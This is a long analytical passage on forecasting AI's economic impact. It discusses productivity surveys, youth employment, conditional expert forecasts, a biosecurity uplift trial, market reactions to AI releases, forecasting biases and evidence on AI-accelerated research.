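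| | Gain executives perceived | Gain implied by revenue and employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

The perceived gain in 2025 was three times the implied one. Both are averages, and the median executive reported no gain that year. The implied figure also relies on executives to judge how much of a change in revenue was due to AI, so it isn't an independent measurement.

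Baslandze and colleagues think the gap mostly reflects delay. Better service may take a year to bring in more customers, and revenue doesn't capture an improvement in quality if the firm charges the same price. They point out that the implied gain for 2026 equals the perceived gain for 2025, as it would if revenue followed about a year behind. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, who could easily overrate next year's revenue if they overrate AI's usefulness. Executives on this survey panel do have a good record of forecasting their own firms' sales, though. Repeating the survey with actual results for 2026 would show whether the revenue arrived.

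In the international survey by Yotzov and his colleagues, more than 80% of firms reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, well below the gains in the US survey, though the countries and questions differed.

### Young workers' jobs

AI could affect employment before it visibly affects productivity, and young workers are the most likely to feel the effect first, because a firm that needs fewer beginners can simply hire fewer of them.

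Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen looked for this in the records of ADP, a large US payroll company. By September 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15% relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the same occupations were mostly unaffected. In an August 2026 update they put the gap at 19%, but found no widespread displacement. Another study, of 285,000 US firms, found that junior employment fell at those that adopted generative AI, mainly because they hired less.

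Imas describes a January 2026 paper by Morgan Frank and colleagues, who found that unemployment risk in occupations exposed to AI began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Something else must have caused that early rise, perhaps the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors later reported that, after allowing for firm-wide changes, the link with AI became statistically significant only in 2024. Imas finds that date more believable because the models of 2022 weren't good enough to replace many people.

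Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official Danish data on pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Firms that encouraged their staff to use chatbots didn't hire fewer young people than other firms. The main model in the paper on the US industry accounts even links AI to a shift towards younger workers.

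These studies cover different countries, periods and groups, so they don't necessarily contradict one another. Young people in the most exposed occupations make up a small part of the workforce, so even a 19% gap among them would barely change total employment. The Danish data also end before coding agents came into wide use. The Federal Reserve staff paper finds evidence of some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, but describes the overall effect on the labour market as small and mixed so far.

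## What experts and markets expect when a milestone arrives

AI's measured effects on productivity and employment are still small. Economists who expect them to stay small may doubt that AI will become much more capable, or they may think that even very capable AI would change the economy slowly. A growth forecast alone can't show which view they hold. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by asking people how likely AI is to reach a stated level of capability, and then what the economy would do if it did, which is the conditional impact.

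### Three scenarios for 2030

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 2.5% of the 4,866 economists and AI experts they contacted ended up in the sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting the answers to correct for this changed the main results only slightly.

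Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. The table gives the economists' average probability for each and their median forecast of annual US growth from 2025 to 2029 if it came true.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Probability | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
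| Moderate | Almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days; driving a taxi anywhere a person can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days; robots that can help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

A capability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use AI, so respondents could assume that laws or customs would limit its use.

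A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Superforecasters gave it 12.6% on average, and the public gave it 18.1%. Some of these probabilities may already be out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 35% of the four- to eight-hour tasks that researchers gave them, so AI may reach the programming ability described in the slow scenario well before 2030.

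### Growth and work if AI advances rapidly

All four groups expected ordinary growth overall and somewhat faster growth in the rapid scenario. These are their median forecasts of annual growth.

| | Overall, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2025–29 | Overall, 2045–49 | Rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
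| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecasts for the separate scenarios fit their overall forecast. Weighting each growth rate by its probability gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3, or about 2.5%, though medians don't have to combine this neatly. An economist who was certain of the rapid scenario would still forecast only 3.3%. So the overall forecast is modest mostly because the economists expect rapid progress to have a small effect on growth, and less because they doubt it will happen.

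The forecasts for 2025–29 are a poor test of conditional impact because the scenarios describe AI in 2030. Even with rapid progress, the most capable systems would not exist for most of 2025–29. The forecasts for 2045–49 are more informative. By then, AI would have been better than people at most tasks for about 15 years, yet the median economist expected annual growth of only 3.5%. That is one percentage point above the overall forecast, although an extra point each year for 25 years would leave the economy about 25% larger.

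The economists expected a bigger change in work. In January 2025, 62.6% of American adults were in the labour force, either working or looking for work. The median economist expected this share to fall to 61.0% by the start of 2030 and 58.3% by 2050. In the rapid scenario, the forecasts were about 59% and 55.0%. Much of the decline comes from an ageing population, so Karger and colleagues estimated AI's part by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which the economists expected 59.2% in 2050. The gap of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people out of 270 million adults, which the team rounded to 10 million.

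The forecasts ranged widely around the medians. When the team pooled the economists' individual forecasts for the rapid scenario, it got about a one-in-seven chance that less than 45% of adults would be in the labour force in 2050.

### What the forecasters disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread:

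**total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages**

The first part is large if growth is hard to predict even when we know what AI can do, and the second is large if growth depends heavily on which scenario comes true. We can split each part further into forecasters' individual uncertainty and the disagreement between them.

| Share of variance | Growth, 2025–29 | Growth, 2045–49 | Labour force, 2050 |
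|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance comes from individual economists' own stated uncertainty. Their disagreements were almost entirely about how AI of a given ability would affect the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive.

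That result depends on the small effect the economists expected. With two scenarios, the variance between them is *p*(1 − *p*)*d*², where *p* is the probability of one scenario and *d* is the difference in expected growth. The team's calculation merged the slow and moderate scenarios, which together imply growth of about 2.3%, so *d* is about one percentage point. With *p* = 0.14, the variance between scenarios is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² ≈ 0.12, about 5% of the total variance of 2.2, as in the table.

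If the economists had thought rapid progress would add ten points to growth, the variance between scenarios would have been 0.14 × 0.86 × 10² ≈ 12, far more than all other sources of variance combined. Disagreement about which scenario was coming would then probably have outweighed disagreement about effects. So the finding describes people who expect highly capable AI to add about a point to growth. It doesn't apply to a debate that includes people who expect explosive growth, which may be part of why Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion.

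Merging the two slower scenarios also treats disagreement over whether progress will be slow or moderate as disagreement about effects. Two respondents may also have pictured different systems under the same label. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this second problem but think it was minor, because the written explanations were fairly consistent. Respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed better software and slower robots.

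### Sensible caution or too little imagination

These forecasts may reflect the economists' knowledge of how long technologies take to bring economic benefits. In their explanations, they most often cited the decades it took for electricity, cars or personal computers to produce a measurable gain in productivity. They also mentioned shortages of power and chips, an ageing population and trade wars. This view fits the slow growth in the hours people use AI at work and the lack of a clear effect on productivity so far.

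Alternatively, respondents may have anchored on past growth and never really imagined the scenario. Karger and colleagues raise this possibility because the survey displayed historical data prominently next to each question. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has. That argument is reasonable if AI resembles earlier technologies. But no earlier economy had machines that could do most jobs as cheaply as people, so the lack of precedent is weak evidence about one that has them.

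The economists also expected AI to assist with 10.1% of US work hours in 2030, or 24.2% in the rapid scenario. This forecast should show fairly soon whether they were too cautious about adoption. The public's forecast on Tetlock and Karger's panel was almost the same as the 10.1%, and it already looks too low on current trends. The survey also gave the economists a starting figure of 3.35% for 2024, which was below the later estimate. If assisted hours exceed the forecast but growth doesn't, the economists will still have been right about the delay that matters most to them.

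Caution about the next few years seems well founded. The forecast for the late 2040s is much harder to defend by delay alone, since 15 years is a long time for machines that are already cheap and reliable to have little effect. Defending it requires another argument, such as Jones and Tonetti's account of weak links, where a few tasks that machines can't do hold back everything else, but the rapid scenario leaves few such tasks.

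### An epidemic-risk forecast and an early milestone

Nobody can score those conditional forecasts for years, but in another case the condition was met within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of practical problem-solving.

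Most participants thought AI would not do this until after 2030. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had done it.

Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk was now five times higher than they had thought. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports that when the institute ran another survey later in 2025, the median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because the second had a different mix of people (30 of the 77 were superforecasters) and also counted outbreaks that caused a trillion dollars of damage. Still, the milestone had happened and the forecast had not risen to the level the earlier experts said it would. They may have pictured an AI that could do much more than pass the test, since they expected such a system to arrive in the 2030s.

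Forecasters in the second survey also predicted the results of a randomised trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks on their own. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025. The table shows the share of each group that forecasters expected to complete the three core tasks, and the share that did.

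| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group of forecasters expected AI to help, but it made no significant difference. They had overestimated what good test scores would mean for beginners in a real laboratory. In contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it on biology problems solved at a computer.

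The trial does not show that the 1.5% forecast was wrong. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four with AI and five without, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes the ratio the forecasters had expected, 27 ÷ 12, or 2.25. They were clearly wrong about how many people would succeed with AI, but AI could still have more than doubled the chance of success without the trial detecting it. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

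The trial also covered only one route to harm. In a post for METR (2026), one of the people who ran it noted that it tested whether AI helps novices, and that measuring AI's effect on teams of experts would require a different and much harder study. He thought the result should lower estimates of the risk from the AI of the time, but that such trials may understate what AI makes possible. Many participants may have been slow to learn to use the models well, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture for it to examine. The models used in the trial are now more than a year old.

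After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell only slightly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% succeeded without it.

Waiting until the end of 2028 won't show which forecast is more accurate either. The chance of a year without an epidemic is 99.7% under the lower forecast and 98.5% under the higher one, so such a year would be very weak evidence for the lower one. For risks this small, intermediate results such as trials are the only practical check on a conditional forecast, though each tests only part of it.

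### Prices as forecasts

Investors also forecast the effects of AI, and they lose money when they are wrong. A share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years, so a sudden price change after an AI release may show how much impact they expect the release to have.

Economists use an event study to isolate the market's reaction to news. They take the change in price around the date of the news and subtract the change they would have expected without the news. Suppose a share falls 10% on the day of a release, while the whole market falls 2%. If the share usually moves in line with the market, the remaining 8 percentage points are the estimated reaction. But other news about the company could have arrived that day, so a study of many releases is much more reliable than a study of one. Researchers can also repeat the calculation with randomly chosen dates to see how often a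 change of that size occurs by chance.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) applied this method to US government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. They chose bonds because the payments are fixed, so the price of a safe bond rises only when investors value future money differently. A share's price can also rise because investors expect higher profits.

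In standard economic theory, the prospect of dramatic change from AI should raise interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or doubt they will be alive, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. Bond yields (the annual return at a bond's current price) should therefore have risen when an AI release made such change seem closer.

Yields on some long-term bonds fell by an average of more than a tenth of a percentage point around AI releases and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi also checked whether the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which the forecast date moved earlier.

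The statistical evidence is moderate. After a correction for testing many bonds, the probability of a result this extreme by chance was about 4% over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% over 30 days on either side. Much of the fall also came in the two or three weeks before the release. Early access to models by some outsiders could explain this, but the earlier start also makes other causes harder to rule out.

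Investors' expectations are even harder to determine. In the simplest model, each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 1.5 points over 30 releases. Another interpretation is that each release made an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, less likely. Andrews and Farboodi consider these numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations. For example, AI might enrich people who save most of what they earn, and they would then buy more bonds.

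Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a more hopeful account, in which faster growth makes it easier for the government to repay its debt. They calculate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would raise the value of US government debt by $1.3 trillion. But if investors saw the debt as safer, the price of insurance against a US default should have dropped, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong sign that it did. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Björkegren found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download.

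The same fall in yields could therefore mean that investors expected either more growth or less. It is reasonable evidence that they thought AI would affect the whole economy, but we can't tell from it whether they expected too much. Share prices are no more informative, since neither the S&P 500 nor the chipmaker Nvidia's stock reacted consistently to the 30 releases.

### The fall in software shares

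Some investors reacted much more strongly to a smaller release. On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic launched plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, to automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Shares in LegalZoom, which sells legal services online, fell by more than 15%, according to Zahn's *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026). ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* put the loss in market value for the S&P 500's software and services companies at $830 billion over six trading days.

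Anthropic released a model for financial work that Thursday, and shares in financial services fell too. Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) quoted an analyst who doubted that the panic was justified, because security concerns would probably keep large companies from using such tools. This forecast about adoption implied that the tools could be as good as investors feared and still do little damage for some time.

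The plug-ins don't account for the whole $830 billion. Software shares were already falling, and Reuters reported only that some investors blamed Anthropic. But the release likely caused much of the fall in legal and data companies' shares, given its timing and which companies fell. The plug-ins were a modest technical advance compared with a new model, but they made it obvious which businesses were at risk.

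By autumn, software shares had recovered and worries about AI disruption had eased. *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) reported on 13 October that a software fund had risen 41% since April. A week earlier, *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) reported that US software shares had reached their highest level of the year as earnings forecasts rose sharply, and that several analysts had concluded the fears were largely overstated. In late November, Emily Herbert of the Financial Times (2026) found that software shares had kept pace with chip shares since the start of the year, in an article that Al Bayan published in Arabic.

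A recovery doesn't prove that investors overreacted in February. Suppose a company is worth 100, and investors learn that there is a 30% chance AI will destroy 60% of its value. The right price is now 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82, an 18% fall. If the danger passes, the price returns to 100, even though 82 was correct at the time. A well-calibrated market would produce this kind of reversal in 70% of such cases.

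Many such cases would provide better evidence of overreaction. If shares that fell on AI news later beat the rest of the market on average, counting the companies that never recovered, then investors were expecting too much damage. One episode can't establish this, because all the software companies faced the same threat and recovered together.

The 41% gain also looks more dramatic than it is, because it starts from a low point and only makes up for a 29% fall. Investors also learned new things in the meantime. In late February, for example, Anthropic announced that Claude would connect to products from several of the companies it had seemed to threaten, which gave investors a good reason to expect less harm.

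The recovery is evidence against the prediction that AI would ruin software companies' profits within months. It is much weaker evidence about the longer run, because the higher share prices depend partly on expected earnings, which are also forecasts. An index can also recover while some of the companies in it don't. For Thomson Reuters, the real test of February's forecast is whether law firms are still paying for Westlaw several years from now.

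## Judging single events and accumulated change

Investors sold software shares in February after one modest AI release, while hundreds of other AI improvements drew no such reaction. Psychologists have found several reasons why people might expect too much of a single event, and other reasons why they might expect too little of gradual change. Most of the experiments did not involve technology, so they show only that AI forecasters could make these errors.

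### Expecting too much of one event

People who predict how an event will affect them tend to think about the event and forget what else will be going on. Psychologists call this focalism. In 2000 Timothy Wilson, Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested it on college football fans, who generally overestimated how long a win or a loss would affect their happiness. Fans who first estimated how much time they would spend on other activities in the days after the game made more moderate predictions.

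David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman had found something similar in 1998, when they surveyed students in California and the Midwest. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both expected someone like themselves to be happier in California. They were apparently thinking about the climate, which has little to do with how satisfied people are.

Both experiments were about feelings, but an equivalent test for technology would be easy to run. Half of a panel would list everything else likely to affect employment next year before forecasting the effect of a new AI model, and the other half would forecast immediately. In the closest real case, forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics after the Navier–Stokes proof. But they were forecasting further proofs, and focalism could still inflate their forecasts of a proof's effect on everything else.

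The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The average prediction was 34 days, and the average thesis took 55. Even when the students assumed everything would go as badly as it possibly could, their average prediction was only 49 days.

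This error is well documented in engineering, where software and construction projects often run late. It may help explain why carmakers missed the dates they announced for driverless cars, though they also had commercial reasons to name early dates. It shouldn't affect outsiders in the same way. When Buehler and his colleagues asked people to predict how long someone else would take to finish a task, their predictions tended to be too long. Outside forecasters have also mostly predicted that AI milestones would arrive later than they did, so the planning fallacy is a poor explanation for any errors they make about impact.

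Another habit is to treat success at a task that is hard for people as a sign of general ability. This works well when judging people, because someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly also book a flight, but AI systems have much more uneven abilities. Patel (2026) says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but can't replace his video editor.

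In laboratory experiments, the economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that people judge an AI's overall performance by human standards of difficulty. They infer too much from its success on tasks that humans find hard, and also from its failure on tasks that humans find easy. The same habit can therefore make people underestimate an AI, for example after a chatbot makes a silly mistake. The experiments concerned judgements of current performance, but forecasts of impact usually start from such judgements.

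METR's recent tests show that AI's success on a hard problem can be a misleading sign of its ability at other tasks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments, although AI was proving famous theorems that same autumn.

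In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains about people who change their minds about a milestone once AI reaches it. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have said that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. Now, he writes, people say that of course AI can do that, and name something it can't do yet.

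The complaint is fair if people name a new test every time, because then no result could change their minds. But some revision is justified. Twenty years ago, anyone who pictured a machine solving a Millennium problem probably pictured one that could also do almost everything else, which today's systems can't. Such a person overestimated the impact of that milestone and is right to lower the estimate now.

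Companies and journalists also gain from bold claims. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term began as marketing, in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project whose organisers needed one attractive label for a mixed set of problems. This argument is about motives and doesn't measure how much anyone exaggerated.

In health research, Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and the news coverage. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. In a long study of political forecasts, Philip Tetlock found that the experts with the highest media profiles were more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. The most famous AI predictions have also done badly, but nobody has shown how much of that comes from incentives and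 how much from people remembering the rashest claims.

### Expecting too little of gradual change

When a quantity keeps multiplying, people usually underestimate where it will end up. In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue rising series of numbers. In one series, a pollution index went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so after another five years the index should be around 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't help.

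Suppose an AI agent can complete tasks that take a person one hour, up from half an hour four months ago. If that length keeps doubling every four months, it will double six times in two years, to 64 hours. A forecaster who instead adds half an hour every four months will expect four hours. After the first four months, the two projections differ by only half an hour, so the forecaster has little warning of how large the gap will become.

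The forecasts of solar power and AI revenue that turned out too low are consistent with this bias, but they don't prove that it was the cause. Professional forecasters can calculate a doubling, so they may have understood the trend but doubted that it would last.

Forecasters who correct for the bias can still overestimate impact if they extend the wrong trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's benchmark with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. By his reconstruction, the best systems of September 2026 should have completed 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That is 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for research tasks at OpenAI.

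The 80% threshold accounts for much of this gap. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, so the same data would give a figure of hours at a 46% threshold. Their success rate seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, but they also fail at many short tasks. Naam discusses the objections that some of the assigned tasks were impossible and that Anthropic's models may be well ahead of OpenAI's. When he uses each company's own models for the comparison, the ratios are still large, at 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

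Anchoring is a different source of low forecasts. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the question. AI forecasters start from what AI can do today, which is a much more reasonable starting point, but they may also stay too close to it.

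Erdil (2025) makes this argument in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, published by Epoch AI in March 2025. He accepts that extending past trends works well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but objects to using it for tasks AI can't do at all. He expects those tasks to provide most of AI's future economic value. In 2013, for example, an influential paper on automation assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could specify in rules. A few years later, economists who had watched AI improve at classification described it as a technology for cheap prediction. In 2016, the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that didn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

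Erdil makes the same criticism of Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity. He considers the estimate reasonable if AI only becomes a better version of today's language models, but much too low if it learns to do other kinds of work.

Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which proves that a machine with about the same computing power can do everything people do. The field still lacks the right learning algorithm. He supposes that finding it could take anywhere from the computation the field has already used (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations) to an upper limit for what evolution used (10⁴⁵). If every power of ten in between is equally likely, and the field uses a thousand times more computation by 2030, it will cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, giving it a roughly 16–20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. Erdil halves this because the model might be wrong,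 then says the true figure should be well above 10%, since companies can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The answer depends almost entirely on the assumption that every power of ten is equally likely, and there is little evidence for that assumption. Erdil's historical examples are more persuasive, but he chose them knowing how they had turned out. They show that anchoring on current systems has misled people, but we can't tell from them how often it does.

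Forecasters may also hesitate to predict anything unprecedented. The psychologist Ward Edwards found a related caution in the 1960s. Suppose one bag contains 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips from it, returning each one before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. Most people say there is a 70–80% chance that the bag is the mostly red one. The correct probability is 97%, because the odds are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1.

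AI forecasters have behaved in a similar way. Even after one Millennium problem had been solved, superforecasters doubted that another would be solved that year, and some of the economists in Karger's survey rejected double-digit growth as unprecedented. But Edwards's participants, unlike AI forecasters, had all the information they needed to work out the right answer. The forecasters' caution could be a mistake or a sensible allowance for what they don't know.

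### One explanation for both errors

In a 2026 Digitopoly column, the economist Shane Greenstein argues that technologists make both of Amara's errors because they neglect the economic system their inventions enter. They overestimate short-term effects because they overlook what slows adoption, such as purchasing departments, incompatible software and employees who like their routines. They also overlook how thousands of firms learn from one another and find uses nobody had planned, which leads them to underestimate long-term effects.

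One of his examples is VideaHealth, which sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists didn't mind the help, but they bought the product for its coloured overlay, which they could show to reluctant patients. Many patients leave with a diagnosis and never come back for the filling. A test of how accurately the software finds cavities would not have revealed this obstacle or the opportunity it presented.

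Greenstein's explanation fits cases where people understood a technology but misjudged how it would be used. It fits less well with METR's first trial, in which economists overestimated how much AI would help programmers by as much as machine-learning experts did. If neglecting economic systems were the main problem, economists should have done better, because they study those systems for a living. The explanation also doesn't account for why people expect the milestones themselves later than they arrive, since that is an error about the technology.

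He thinks nobody in 1995 could have designed the internet of 2025, because the necessary knowledge was spread among firms that had not yet tried anything. If he is right, considering the economic system would correct people's overestimate of the early effect, but would only make them less certain about the later one.

### How small changes add up

When inventions make each other more useful, their effects multiply. The AAC audio format compressed music better than MP3, and licensing groups made it easier for companies to pay for the patents. Apple then built the iPod and its music store around AAC. Each of these would have been worth much less without the others.

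Suppose ten improvements each raise the value of AI by 10%. Adding them up gives a gain of 100%, but if each builds on the last, the gain is 1.1¹⁰ − 1, or 159%. Someone who judges each improvement correctly but adds up the gains will therefore underestimate their combined effect.

Many tasks can also become worth handing to AI at about the same time. Suppose a business will use AI for a task only if the AI gets it wrong at most 2% of the time, and error rates halve every year. The table shows 850 tasks, grouped by how often AI gets them wrong today.

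| Error rate today | Number of tasks | Years until AI is useful |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4% | 50 | 1 |
| 4–8% | 150 | 2 |
| 8–16% | 400 | 3 |
| 16–32% | 250 | 4 |

AI improves at the same rate each year, but it takes on eight times as many new tasks in the third year as in the first. This can happen without a milestone that year. Falling prices have the same effect when many uses are slightly too expensive. The jump depends on the tasks being bunched together, and nobody knows whether real tasks are. If every row had the same number, the business would hand over tasks at a steady rate.

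Improvements accumulate with the greatest consequences when AI speeds up AI research. Patel (2026) collects some of the evidence in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the heaviest users among the researchers increased their daily use of coding agents from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 over one summer. These figures measure how much researchers use AI and are only weak evidence of how much they gain from it.

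After three months inside Anthropic, METR estimated that progress on well-scoped tasks was about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If "most" means more than half of the extra speed, AI alone would account for a factor between 1.5 and 2. In April, Anthropic had said that AI was still well short of doubling its pace. Outsiders can't check METR's estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

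As a rival explanation, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed, in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused it. That acceleration came with reasoning models, which companies train by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic may have gone through the same change a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, except on one of its four measures, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. If each company speeds up once when it adopts a new method, the gains are real but aren't self-reinforcing.

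### Faster gains in pretraining

A second acceleration appeared in November 2026. In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict the next piece of text, and "loss" measures how badly they do it. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data covered 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

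overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of code a probability of e^−0.99, or 37%, and the later model 47%. No one could have told from this ten-point improvement that models would start proving famous theorems. Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

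Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would take nearly three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

That calculation assumes the new rate will last, but there are reasons to doubt that it will. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved its problems, it could apply two years of research at once and then use computing power that was already available. On this account, much of the acceleration is catching up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample was small and that OpenAI had changed how its models split text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

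Loss can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. According to Mowshowitz, loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while AI went from struggling with school mathematics contests to winning olympiad gold. Those gains came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that loss doesn't capture those stages at all.

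Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indices of AI capability show no matching break in 2026. It adds that METR's figure could range from four to ten times depending on how one fits the trend, and that the decline in Anthropic's loss has sped up less clearly than the decline in OpenAI's. The data are therefore much stronger evidence of faster pretraining at one company than of a sevenfold acceleration of AI.

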